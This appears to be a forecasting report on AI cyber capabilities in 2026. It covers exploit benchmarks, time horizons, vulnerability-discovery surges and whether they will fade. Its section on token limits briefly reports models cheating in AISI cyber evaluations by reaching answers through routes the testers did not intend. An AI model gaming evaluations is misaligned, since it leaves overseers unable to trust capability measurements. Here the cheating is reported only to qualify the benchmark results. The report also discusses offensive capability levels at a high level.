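| 2023 to 2025 | 2.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 2024 to 2025 | 4.1 years | 8.4 years |

The jump equals more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate only if the earlier trend is a straight line from 2020 to 2025. AI Impacts leans towards an exponential fit in ambiguous cases, and the yearly increases in CVE records were mostly getting larger, so the exponential column is the better guide.

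A monthly count gives a larger jump than a yearly one. Issuers published almost four times as many records in October as in January. At 20% growth a year, that is 7.5 years of growth in nine months, or a discontinuity of 6.8 years. However, January may have been unusually quiet, and a yearly total is less sensitive to one quiet month.

This was a real break from the earlier trend. Even at 40% a year, the fastest earlier growth rate, the full-year jump would equal 1.8 years of growth. Extra cataloguing by GitHub and VulnCheck cannot explain the break either, because removing the roughly 10,800 records it might have added only reduces the ten-month discontinuity from 3.5 years to 2.8. But the break is in the number of published records, which can rise because models improve, people search more, or companies publish more of what they find.

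### Seven months ahead at writing exploits

Benchmark scores are a more direct measure of what models can do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index called the Cyber-ECI. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can turn a weakness into an attack. ExploitBench, for example, gives a model descriptions of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how much control the model gains over the program. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws in that engine, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs.

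An average of the raw scores would be misleading, because companies rarely test their models on the same benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. Epoch AI's general index solves this by estimating an ability C for every model and a difficulty D for every benchmark, and the Cyber-ECI uses a modified version of the method. The expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a says how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 1, a model three points above the difficulty scores 95% and one five points above it scores 99%. An easy benchmark therefore hardly distinguishes two very good models, even if one is much better.

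People disagreed early on about Mythos Preview partly because it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on several of the first benchmarks used to compare them, so the two looked alike. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger.

The Cyber-ECI had been rising in a straight line since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

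The seven-month jump is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but that threshold suits bridges and ships better than a field whose trend is little more than a year old. The jump was about half as long as the period Epoch AI used to define the trend. That short period also makes the result less certain, since another year of data could have changed the estimated slope.

Much of the jump comes from four tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks and Anthropic's smart-contract benchmark. Epoch AI estimated that only about 65% of the ExploitGym flaws could lead to the required attack, so it treated 65% as a perfect score. Any assumed maximum of 50% or more would have given much the same result.

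In the Firefox experiment, Mythos Preview built about 90 times as many exploits as Opus 4.6, but an index of many tests puts the jump at about seven months. The index is a better measure of general progress than that ratio, because one modest improvement can take a single task from nearly impossible to routine.

Models could write exploits before Mythos Preview. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, describes agents that built more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Claude Opus 4.5 solved four. In January, Heelan expected that the number of tokens attackers could process would soon limit their operations, rather than the number of hackers they employed.

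Exploit development jumped in April 2026 by an amount that is large for this field but small by historical standards. That jump alone does not show that progress has been faster since. AI Impacts normally waits for two jumps in a row before it assumes a new, faster trend, and Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview.

### How long a task can a model complete?

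A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. Researchers test the model on tasks of different lengths, fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which the curve crosses the chosen rate, such as 80%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

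AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research company, measured horizons on 291 tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon doubled every 9.8 months across models released since 2019, but every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. A smaller, earlier study, Peters (2025), *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, found a doubling time of about 5 months.

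| Estimate | Period | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Five years to mid-2025 | 50% | 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| AISI, first estimate | To November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, second estimate | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus, all models | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, recent models | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |

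Whether a new model looks like a break depends on the earlier trend it is compared with. Suppose the best horizon grows 16-fold in a year, which is four doublings. If the earlier doubling time was 8 months, that growth would have taken 32 months on trend, so it came 20 months early. If the doubling time was 4.7 months, it came only about 7 months early.

The most recent models in Lyptus's study were above both of its trend lines even before Mythos Preview. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 3.1 and 3.2 hours, respectively. In mid-2025, the best models in Peters's study had a horizon of six minutes. Going from 6 minutes to 3.2 hours takes five doublings, which would be very fast growth for about eight months. But *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists clear weaknesses in the earlier study,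 including that each model had only one attempt at each task. Fitting one line to both results would mix a change in the test with a change in the models.

#### Too few long tasks

AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit on how much text the model could process. When a model passes a test nearly every time, the test can show that the model's horizon is long but can't distinguish a horizon of 15 hours from one of 150 hours.

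The longest task in this suite takes 12 hours, so the suite couldn't show a ten-year jump. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon to 12 hours takes about five and a half doublings, or 26 months of progress at the February rate. Ten years at that rate would multiply the horizon by almost 50 million, from 16 minutes to about 1,500 years of non-stop work.

The task lengths are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, and it has few timings for the six longest. The February trend does not depend on any one model, though, since leaving out any single model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from the data of METR, a non-profit that measures horizons on software tasks.

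#### The limit on tokens

AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare old and new models under the same conditions. When Lyptus raised its limit from two million to ten million tokens, the horizon grew from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, the higher limit alone added the equivalent of ten months of progress, more than the seven months by which Mythos Preview beat the trend on the Cyber-ECI.

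A fixed token limit makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it can hide progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that raising the limit changes both how good the best models look and how fast they seem to improve. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* explains that newer models gain more from extra tokens. Suppose an old model's horizon is 1 hour with a low limit and 1.5 hours with a high one, and a model released ten months later reaches 4 and 12 hours. The doubling time is then 5 months with the low limit and 3.3 months with the high one.

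A real attacker would have little reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens. AISI found that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated networks. The measured horizons are therefore probably too short, and the trend may be too slow.

Cheating, by contrast, could inflate the results. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer by a route the testers did not intend may receive credit for a skill it lacks. If newer models cheat more often, part of the apparent progress does not reflect greater skill.

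Three groups using different tasks found doubling times of roughly four to six months, which is good evidence that growth has been faster since 2024. The evidence for a separate jump in April 2026 is weaker because the tests contain few long tasks. AISI was unsure whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

### From Mythos Preview to GPT-6.2 Astra

Results from the autumn suggest that April was not a one-off. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, runs CyScenarioBench, a benchmark in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores for models from different developers are comparable. The table combines Epoch AI's list with the later results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

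| Model | Average success rate on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 22 points higher than Mythos 5, a gain three times as large as Mythos 5's over Mythos Preview. But the benchmark has only ten long scenarios, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of them, so the benchmark will soon be too easy as well.

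According to OpenAI figures reported in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on the original ExploitBench and 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, where the highest achievable score may be only about 65%. The rebuilt ExploitBench is useful for measuring the next model, but forecasters can't place the 39.0% on a trend made up of scores from the original version.

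The most dramatic result is from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network AISI has built, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run and both Astra models succeeded every time. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*), so its true success rate is unlikely to be below about 78%.

A jump from 0% to 100% can come from steady progress as well as from a break in the trend. An attack on a network has many steps, and one failure can ruin it. AISI's easier network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each step and cannot recover from a failure, it completes all 32 about 3% of the time. That rises to 19% if the chance per step is 95%, and to 72% if it is 99%. The Cyber-ECI partly avoids this problem by counting how many steps a model completes on average.

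AI Impacts requires at least two earlier data points to calculate a discontinuity, so it would not calculate one for Zero Energy, for which GPT-5.6 Sol provides only a zero. Risk ratings also call for caution, because a model that crosses from one level to the next may have improved a lot or only slightly. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical", which requires a model to build working exploits for many hardened, real-world systems without human help.

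The jump has also started to reach models that anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that on 16 October the best of these, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on the Cyber-ECI. Six to seven months earlier was between mid-March and mid-April, either just before or just after Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners on 7 April. GLM-5.3 also turned published Firefox fixes into one-click exploits before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

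Together, the later results make a lasting acceleration in exploit development more likely than it seemed in June. A Cyber-ECI value for GPT-6 Astra, measured on tests that the model cannot yet max out, would strengthen the case.

### Did models get better at finding flaws?

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview "demonstrates a leap" both in finding vulnerabilities and in exploiting them. Epoch AI accepts the claim about exploitation but has not so far accepted the one about discovery. In June, it found no benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. The closest was a private benchmark that Anthropic had built from OSS-Fuzz projects, but it also tested exploitation.

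The best evidence for a jump in discovery comes from the companies that used Mythos Preview. Epoch AI counted the High and Critical vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations disclosed, and found that the count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. In June it reached about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Mythos Preview (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

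Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new classes of vulnerability. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that AI had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it credited leading models in general, including OpenAI's. Its statement is evidence about AI in 2026, but it doesn't show whether Mythos Preview improved on the model before it.

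The curl project is a harder test because its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview searched the code. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four others that were not real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools.

The curl result is only one case, but it is informative because earlier AI tools had already searched the code. The old flaws in OpenBSD had survived years of human review, but that does not show that an earlier AI model would have missed them. If Mythos Preview searched in a fundamentally new way, it should have started a new yield curve at curl and found a batch of flaws that the earlier tools could not reach. It did not, though curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world and may have had very few vulnerabilities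 left.

The startup AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. But recognising a known flaw can be much easier than finding an unknown one. For example, a small model that flags 80% of vulnerable functions and 10% of sound ones would flag eight out of ten functions in a test containing only vulnerable ones. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them vulnerable, it would flag the same eight along with 999 sound ones, so somebody would have to check about 126 reports for each real flaw. AISLE's result shows that small models have some of the necessary knowledge, but not that they could have done the search at a reasonable cost.

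Results from whole searches are more convincing. Bajaj and colleagues found the collision in the Linux kernel in March 2026, the month before Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview, so they presumably used an earlier model. Opus 4.6 had also reported 112 real bugs in Firefox. An agent guided by experts and paired with a fuzzer has help that a model working alone lacks, but these cases show that earlier models could find serious flaws in well-tested software.

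Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, but that its predecessors were too. In its view, the clearest gains are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are severe. Those gains can matter a great deal because they reduce the work of checking reports, even if the model finds no additional flaws.

### Separating ability from spending

In spring 2026 Anthropic's partners received both a better model and the credits to run much larger searches, so a comparison of 2025 with 2026 can't separate the two effects. The next table shows two hypothetical cases.

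| Search | Flaws found if spending matters more | Flaws found if the model matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, small budget | 100 | 100 |
| Older model, large budget | 300 | 120 |
| Newer model, small budget | 120 | 300 |
| Newer model, large budget | 360 | 360 |

In both cases an observer sees 100 flaws in the first year and 360 in the second, which is about the rise Epoch AI measured in May. Only the searches in the two middle rows show what caused the rise, and companies have little reason to run them, because few would spend a large budget on an old model when a better one is available.

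Forecasts depend on whether spending or the model caused most of the rise. If it was spending, the count could fall as soon as the credits run out, and other companies could have had a similar surge earlier by spending more. If it was the model, an ordinary budget will keep yielding more flaws than it used to, at least until the ones the model can find run low.

A fair test would give both models the same budget and the same versions of the same programs, with no access to each other's findings. The budget should be set in money rather than tokens, because stronger models often cost more per token. It should also cover human checking, or a model that produces many false alarms will look cheaper than it is. Testers should try several budgets, because newer models benefit more from large ones. A forecaster could then plot a curve for each model showing how much it finds for a given amount of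 money.

The closest thing to such a test since June is Irregular's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, another of its benchmarks. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Each challenge sets a goal, such as running code on a database server, and the model has to work out how to reach it. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the challenges, and GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

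GPT-6 Astra also found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system and one in a common browser's JavaScript engine. According to Irregular, Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's at the same price per token, so extra spending seems unlikely to explain the improvement.

The comparison still doesn't measure discovery at a fixed cost. Some challenges can be solved with a known vulnerability, and all of them require a working attack, so a model that improved only at exploitation would also score higher. The comparison also assumes equal prices, which may be wrong, and counts only the cost of successful runs, although failed runs make up the larger part of most searches.

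The result is also hard to convert into months of progress. Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy ones, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any in the hardest group, Elite. If Hard challenges are no harder than Medium ones for these models, the groups are not a scale that can measure a jump.

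Discovery probably improved between those two models, since GPT-6 Astra could hardly have exploited zero-days without finding them. For Mythos Preview, a leap in discovery remains unproven, and the curl result is some evidence against a very large one. A good way to settle the question would be to repeat Anthropic's OpenBSD search with Opus 4.6, using the same $20,000 budget and the same unpatched code but no internet access, and count the real flaws it finds. If it found several dozen, as Mythos Preview did, most of the apparent leap in discovery would have come from spending that much on the search.

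## Will the surge in findings fade as earlier ones did?

If agents kept searching the same code, the number of new finds per year would soon stop growing, even with prices falling fast. Instead, the number of records that credit an AI system has grown almost ninefold a year. That is hard to explain unless finders keep moving to code that nobody has searched well, or keep getting models that find different flaws. The surge should fade once both slow down. Security practitioners disagree about when that will happen, and the public records showed no sign of the surge fading by November 2026.

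### A baseline for code that agents have already searched

The baseline starts from the law that Böhme and Falk derived for fuzzers. Each doubling of the total search adds the same number of flaws, b, provided that neither the code nor the tool changes. Suppose that a dollar buys g times as much searching each year and that spending grows s-fold each year. After the first few years, the total search then grows g × s-fold annually, so

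new finds per year ≈ b × log₂(g × s)

If spending stays constant (s = 1) and prices fall 4.7-fold a year, each year the total search doubles about 2.2 times and yields 2.2 × b new flaws. The table shows other cases for a large collection of programs, with b = 100.

| Yearly fall in price | Yearly growth in spending | New flaws per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2-fold | 100 |
| 4.7-fold | None | 223 |
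| 4.7-fold | 2-fold | 323 |
| 13-fold | None | 370 |
| 4.7-fold | 10-fold | 555 |

The number of flaws found each year stays constant in every one of these rows, so none shows growth. A company that doubles its budget every year spends 32 times as much after five years and still finds 323 flaws a year.

The number of records that credit AI grew 8.8-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 14.8. To increase its yearly finds that much on code it had already searched, a company would have to double its total search almost 20 times in the next year instead of 2.2 times. That is about 800,000-fold growth, and spending would have to rise well over 100,000-fold even after the fall in prices. At the low end of the interval, spending would still have to rise several hundredfold. Repeated searches of the same code with the same tool therefore can't explain the growth.

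### What could produce ninefold growth?

The arithmetic is very different for code that nobody has searched. If each new program gets one search of fixed size, finds are roughly proportional to the amount of searching. With prices falling 4.7-fold a year, spending then has to grow only 1.9-fold to produce 8.8-fold growth. Across the whole interval, the required growth in spending is 1.1-fold to 3.1-fold, which is easy to believe for 2026. Better models or a greater willingness to credit AI could also have contributed, but extending the search to new programs would be enough to explain the surge.

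That kind of growth ends when the unsearched code runs out, and the cost of computing may not delay this for long. Brumley's search of Debian covered 37,391 programs. Searching each of them once, at the $20,000 that Anthropic spent on OpenBSD, would cost about $750 million. If prices fall 4.7-fold a year, that would drop to $160 million after one year and $34 million after two. The total would probably be lower still, because most of these programs are far smaller than OpenBSD, a whole operating system. A few large companies could pay for a first search of all of them.

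The number of people available to check reports and fix flaws is a tighter limit. If each search produced five reports and each report took four hours to check, the checking alone would take about 750,000 hours, or a year's work for 370 people, before any time spent writing fixes. Pesoli (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argues that validating reports, prioritising them and fixing the flaws now hold defenders up as much as finding flaws does, and that open-source maintainers' capacity for this work does not grow automatically with the number of reports. Software users have the same problem. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, mention that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos had found.

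If too few people were available to process reports, published vulnerabilities would lag behind discoveries. Finders could run out of easy flaws in 2027 while maintainers were still working through reports from 2026, so the catalogue of published vulnerabilities might keep growing for a year or more after discovery had peaked.

Some code has also hardly been searched yet. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's site, predicts that AI will soon find vulnerabilities in commercial products without access to their source code. If so, searches could shift to closed-source software when open-source projects yield fewer bugs. Many of the bugs found there may never become public, because companies can fix them quietly.

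Developers also keep writing new code, possibly faster than before. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, estimated in May 2026 that the last two kernel releases contained about 20% more changes than earlier ones, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt*. If the number of bugs per changed line stays stable, as Görz and colleagues found for OSS-Fuzz projects, 20% more changed code means roughly 20% more new bugs to find. Whole programs have also become cheap to write. One group used agents to turn curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in just over three weeks, and put the cost at $8,600.

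### Do agents follow the fuzzing law?

Part of the law holds for agents automatically. If people run the same agent on the same code many times, and every run has the same chance of finding a given flaw, each run finds fewer new flaws on average than the one before, for the same mathematical reason as with random inputs. But each doubling of effort won't necessarily find the same number of new flaws. That depends on how much the flaws vary in difficulty for the agent, which someone has to measure.

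Nobody seems to have published this measurement, which would plot distinct, confirmed flaws against the number of runs or tokens, with the model and the code held fixed. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD would be enough to draw the curve if the company published which runs found which flaws. Without such a curve, b is unknown for agents, and the baseline gives only the shape of a forecast.

An agent's yield could level off sooner than a fuzzer's. Böhme and Falk's law covers only fuzzers that make random choices. A tool that did the same thing every time would find nothing new on its second run, and an agent that reads the same file and forms the same hypothesis each time is nearly as repetitive. An agent may also never find a flaw it doesn't understand, even one that a fuzzer could hit by chance.

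The yield could also hold up for longer, because one find can make the next one easier. The yield formula assumes instead that finding one bug doesn't change how hard the others are to find. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, has noticed that as soon as the project announces new vulnerabilities, many people have models look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes (Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, and other posts from autumn 2026). Fixes are a sensible place to look, because a 2017 study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes had failed to remove the vulnerability completely.

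New models depart further from the law, because each may start a new curve. If a company changes models two or three times a year, and each new model makes another group of flaws easy to find, the yearly yield could stay high even though each model's yield falls quickly.

The curl project shows that one model's result can be misleading. Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability in curl, of low severity, which suggested that this heavily audited program had few left. But by November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, roughly a third of all those in its history. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the project fixed 22 of them in one October release. One of the 22 was rated High, a rating that curl had given to only two other published flaws since 2021.

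These finds show that a nearly empty result from one strong model was poor evidence that the code was nearly free of flaws. They don't show whether the cause was better models or more searching, since curl received hundreds of reports within a few months, and Stenberg believes that every one involved AI to some extent.

### What duplicates reveal

When several people search the same code, the number of duplicate reports indicates how far the search has progressed. Suppose one team finds F flaws, and a second team then searches equally hard with the same model but without seeing the first team's results. The second team doubles the total search, so under the fuzzing law it adds only b new flaws. If F is ten times b, 90% of the second team's reports are duplicates.

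The share of duplicates rises quickly as more teams join. Together, 32 such teams do 32 times as much searching as one team, which is five doublings, so they find F + 5b = 15b distinct flaws. But they send 32 × 10b = 320b reports, about 21 for each distinct flaw.

The Linux kernel's developers describe something similar. Torvalds complained in May of "enormous duplication" from different people finding the same bugs with the same tools, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. The kernel's new documentation warns that several researchers often report such a bug on the same day. Willy Tarreau, who handles reports on the kernel's security list, wrote in a comment on LWN's page about *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, perhaps ten a week in the past year, and five to ten a day since the start of 2026. He said duplicates,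 which had never happened before, were arriving daily.

Before AI, independent finders seldom discovered the same flaw. The research organisation RAND estimated in 2017 that other people rediscovered about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At that rate, a flaw has an even chance of staying secret for about 12 years. In October 2026, by contrast, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and attackers were trying to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

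Valsorda (2026) argues that coordinated disclosure rests on assumptions that no longer hold. Maintainers owed researchers a quick response because the researchers offered rare insight and kept it confidential. If anyone with the same model can find the flaw, the insight is not rare and keeping it confidential protects very little.

The kernel and PHP cases don't give a new rediscovery rate to compare with RAND's, because people notice a flaw that three parties report but rarely write about the thousands that only one person found. The flaws in RAND's study were also ones their owners had chosen to keep secret, and they may have been unusually hard to find.

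Duplicates can also help estimate how many flaws remain, but only if the searches use different methods. Suppose two independent searches of a program each find 100 flaws. If 50 appear in both, each search found about half of the flaws, so the program had about 200. If only five appear in both, it had about 2,000. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

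This method would fail if both teams used the same model. They could report the same 100 flaws because the model always finds those, and both miss thousands that it can't find. Most of the duplicates on the kernel list may have arisen this way, since Torvalds blamed shared tools. The duplicates suggest that people are running out of flaws that current models can easily find, but they are weak evidence of what the next model will find.

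OpenAI's search of the kernel found 948 flaws, about a third of which people were already discussing publicly. If people had found those independently and by other means, they had probably also found roughly a third of all the flaws of that type that such searches could reach. The true share is likely to be lower, because different methods tend to find the same easy flaws first. So before OpenAI's search, there were probably at least two unknown flaws for every known one among such flaws.

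### Are vulnerabilities sparse or plentiful?

Twenty years ago, researchers were already arguing about depletion, the fall in the number of findable vulnerabilities as people find and fix them. Lbath and colleagues summarise the two best-known results. In 2005, Rescorla found no clear depletion in mature software. A year later, Ozment and Schechter found that discoveries in OpenBSD had declined after years of audits.

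Both results could be right, because flaws run out only if people remove them faster than developers add them. OpenBSD's developers were unusually thorough in auditing their code, whereas an ordinary product might get too little attention for any decline to show. A decline in finds also doesn't prove that few flaws remain. Two decades after Ozment and Schechter's study, Mythos Preview produced several dozen findings in OpenBSD, including a 27-year-old flaw. The human auditors were probably running out only of the flaws they were able to find.

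Schneier framed the question in 2014 as whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. Fixing 90 vulnerabilities makes a program much harder to attack if it had 100, but makes almost no difference if it had 100,000. The answer determines whether a surge of discoveries makes software much safer or mostly creates work.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) quotes two experts on whether vulnerabilities are scarce. The security researcher Dan Geer thought they were scarce enough for someone to corner the world market in them. Schneier thought they were plentiful but unevenly distributed, so removing the easy ones would still help a great deal.

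Spring goes further and argues that the supply of vulnerabilities is practically unlimited. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, a 1950s result in computing theory, which proves that no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Being free of vulnerabilities is such a property, so no procedure can determine for every program whether it is free of them. Spring also points out that a program may follow its specification perfectly and still cause harm because the design was wrong.

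The theorem is weaker support for a lasting surge than it may appear. It rules out a method that works on every program, but people can still prove that a particular program is free of certain flaws. Even if the supply of bugs is unlimited, under the fuzzing law each one costs more to find than the last. For a forecast, the number of flaws worth more than they cost to find matters more than the number that exist.

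Whether the surge fades may also depend on how serious a flaw has to be to count. In November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for searching open-source projects that sign up. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs at all and one as completely wrong. Stenberg complains that models find strange combinations of curl's options that nobody is likely to use, and he considers the number of possible combinations almost infinite. curl may therefore contain many trivial flaws but few dangerous ones.

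However, curl had recently raised its requirements for calling a bug a vulnerability, which makes the low confirmation rate weaker evidence of depletion. In this batch, 80% of the reports turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with an average of about 43% across all of curl's 2026 reports. The new standard probably explains some of the difference.

### The arguments for and against an end

Lbath and colleagues cite three predictions that the surge will end once people have finished searching existing code for vulnerabilities. The predictions come from Heather Adkins, who drew a conceptual graph of the whole surge in August 2026; a report on that year's meeting of Linux kernel maintainers; and Jason Clinton, who warned in October that things would get much worse before they got better.

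On this view, the surge will fade because a program contains a limited backlog of old flaws that current tools can find. If people fix these faster than developers add new ones, the backlog shrinks, and eventually finders have only recent mistakes to report. Tarreau suspected in March that the kernel was "purging a long backlog", but expected the mess to last a few years. Torvalds likewise called AI-discovered bugs "short-term pain" with long-term benefits.

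Alex Gaynor, a security engineer who works for Anthropic, recommends making whole classes of vulnerability impossible instead of repairing flaws one at a time. *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* (Gaynor, 2026) compares the surge with the time when coverage-guided fuzzers became good enough to find vulnerabilities in almost anything that reads a file format. Such a surge overwhelms a team that tries to get back to normal by patching each flaw.

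Gaynor describes, for example, an old web application of a few hundred thousand lines in which every database query was vulnerable to SQL injection, where an attacker hides commands in user input. The team wrote one safe function for running queries, moved every query to it and banned all other methods. This removed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two and kept them from returning. Gaynor also notes that six of the ten most common causes of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 can be fixed systemically in this way.

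There is good evidence that moving to memory-safe languages can work on a large scale. Lbath and colleagues report that as Google made this change in Android, memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of the platform's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. But the benefit depends on the program. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented only 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

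In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg (2026) accepts that fixing flaws faster than developers add them must reduce the total, but doubts that curl is close to zero. He expects future tools to find bugs that today's tools miss, and notes that every fix can introduce a new one. In October he expected no decrease in reports for at least several months.

Others doubt that even much better models could eliminate every security bug. *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (Saxe, 2026) separates easy bugs, which a tool can recognise from the code, from hard ones that depend on knowing what the software is for and who should be allowed to do what. Modern programs also depend on other organisations' systems, whose code the searcher can't see. Saxe's argument is convincing about the last few flaws, but the surge could fade long before only those remain.

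Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, expects AI to keep uncovering critical flaws for years, and said the company already knew of further severe vulnerabilities in critical software (TechSpot, *AI will keep uncovering critical software flaws for years, says Cloudflare CEO*, 2026). Outsiders can't check the second claim, but it fits the evidence that many findings are still private.

These positions are partly compatible, because discoveries in one program can fall sharply after a thorough sweep while the total keeps rising as finders move to other programs. The main disagreement is about how much each new model will find. If each finds only the few flaws the last one missed, the first sweep will be the largest. But if each can find another large group of flaws, software will go through several sweeps, and a later one could be the largest.

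### How the November scenario works

In the scenario by Lbath and colleagues, AI-credited records peak and then halve every 10 to 24 months. Only the growth before the peak comes from data on these records. The date of the peak comes from the three practitioners' opinions about when the surge will end, and the half-life comes from the history of fuzzing and audits.

The fuzzing law implies that, with constant effort on unchanged code, the number of finds per month is inversely proportional to the time since the search began, so the half-life lengthens instead of staying constant. The monthly number halves between month 10 and month 20, but doesn't halve again until month 40. If prices also fall 4.7-fold a year, the baseline shows no continuing decline. OSS-Fuzz's projects also departed from a steady halving, with a steep early fall followed by a long, nearly flat stretch. The scenario could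 therefore be about right for the first year or two after a peak and much too low after that.

Even if the scenario is right, most AI-credited records would come after the monthly count peaked. The months after the peak would total about 14 times the peak month's count with a half-life of 10 months, or 35 times with one of 24 months. Growth at 8.8-fold a year up to the peak would have produced only about 5.5 times the peak month's count. The real total before the peak would be somewhat higher, because growth would slow as the peak approached, but most records would probably still come afterward. A maintainer who took the first monthly decline as a sign that the work was nearly over could be very wrong.

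The scenario covers only records that name an AI system. If finders stop mentioning their tools because everybody uses them, the number of such records could fall even while AI finds more flaws than ever.

### What the age of bugs shows

The 6- to 11-fold rise in reports of severe bugs at least ten years old mostly followed the general rise in records. According to Lbath and colleagues, the share of old bugs among records with a known age rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. That share would fall if old bugs were running out, and Lbath and colleagues see no sign of this so far in the code they could date.

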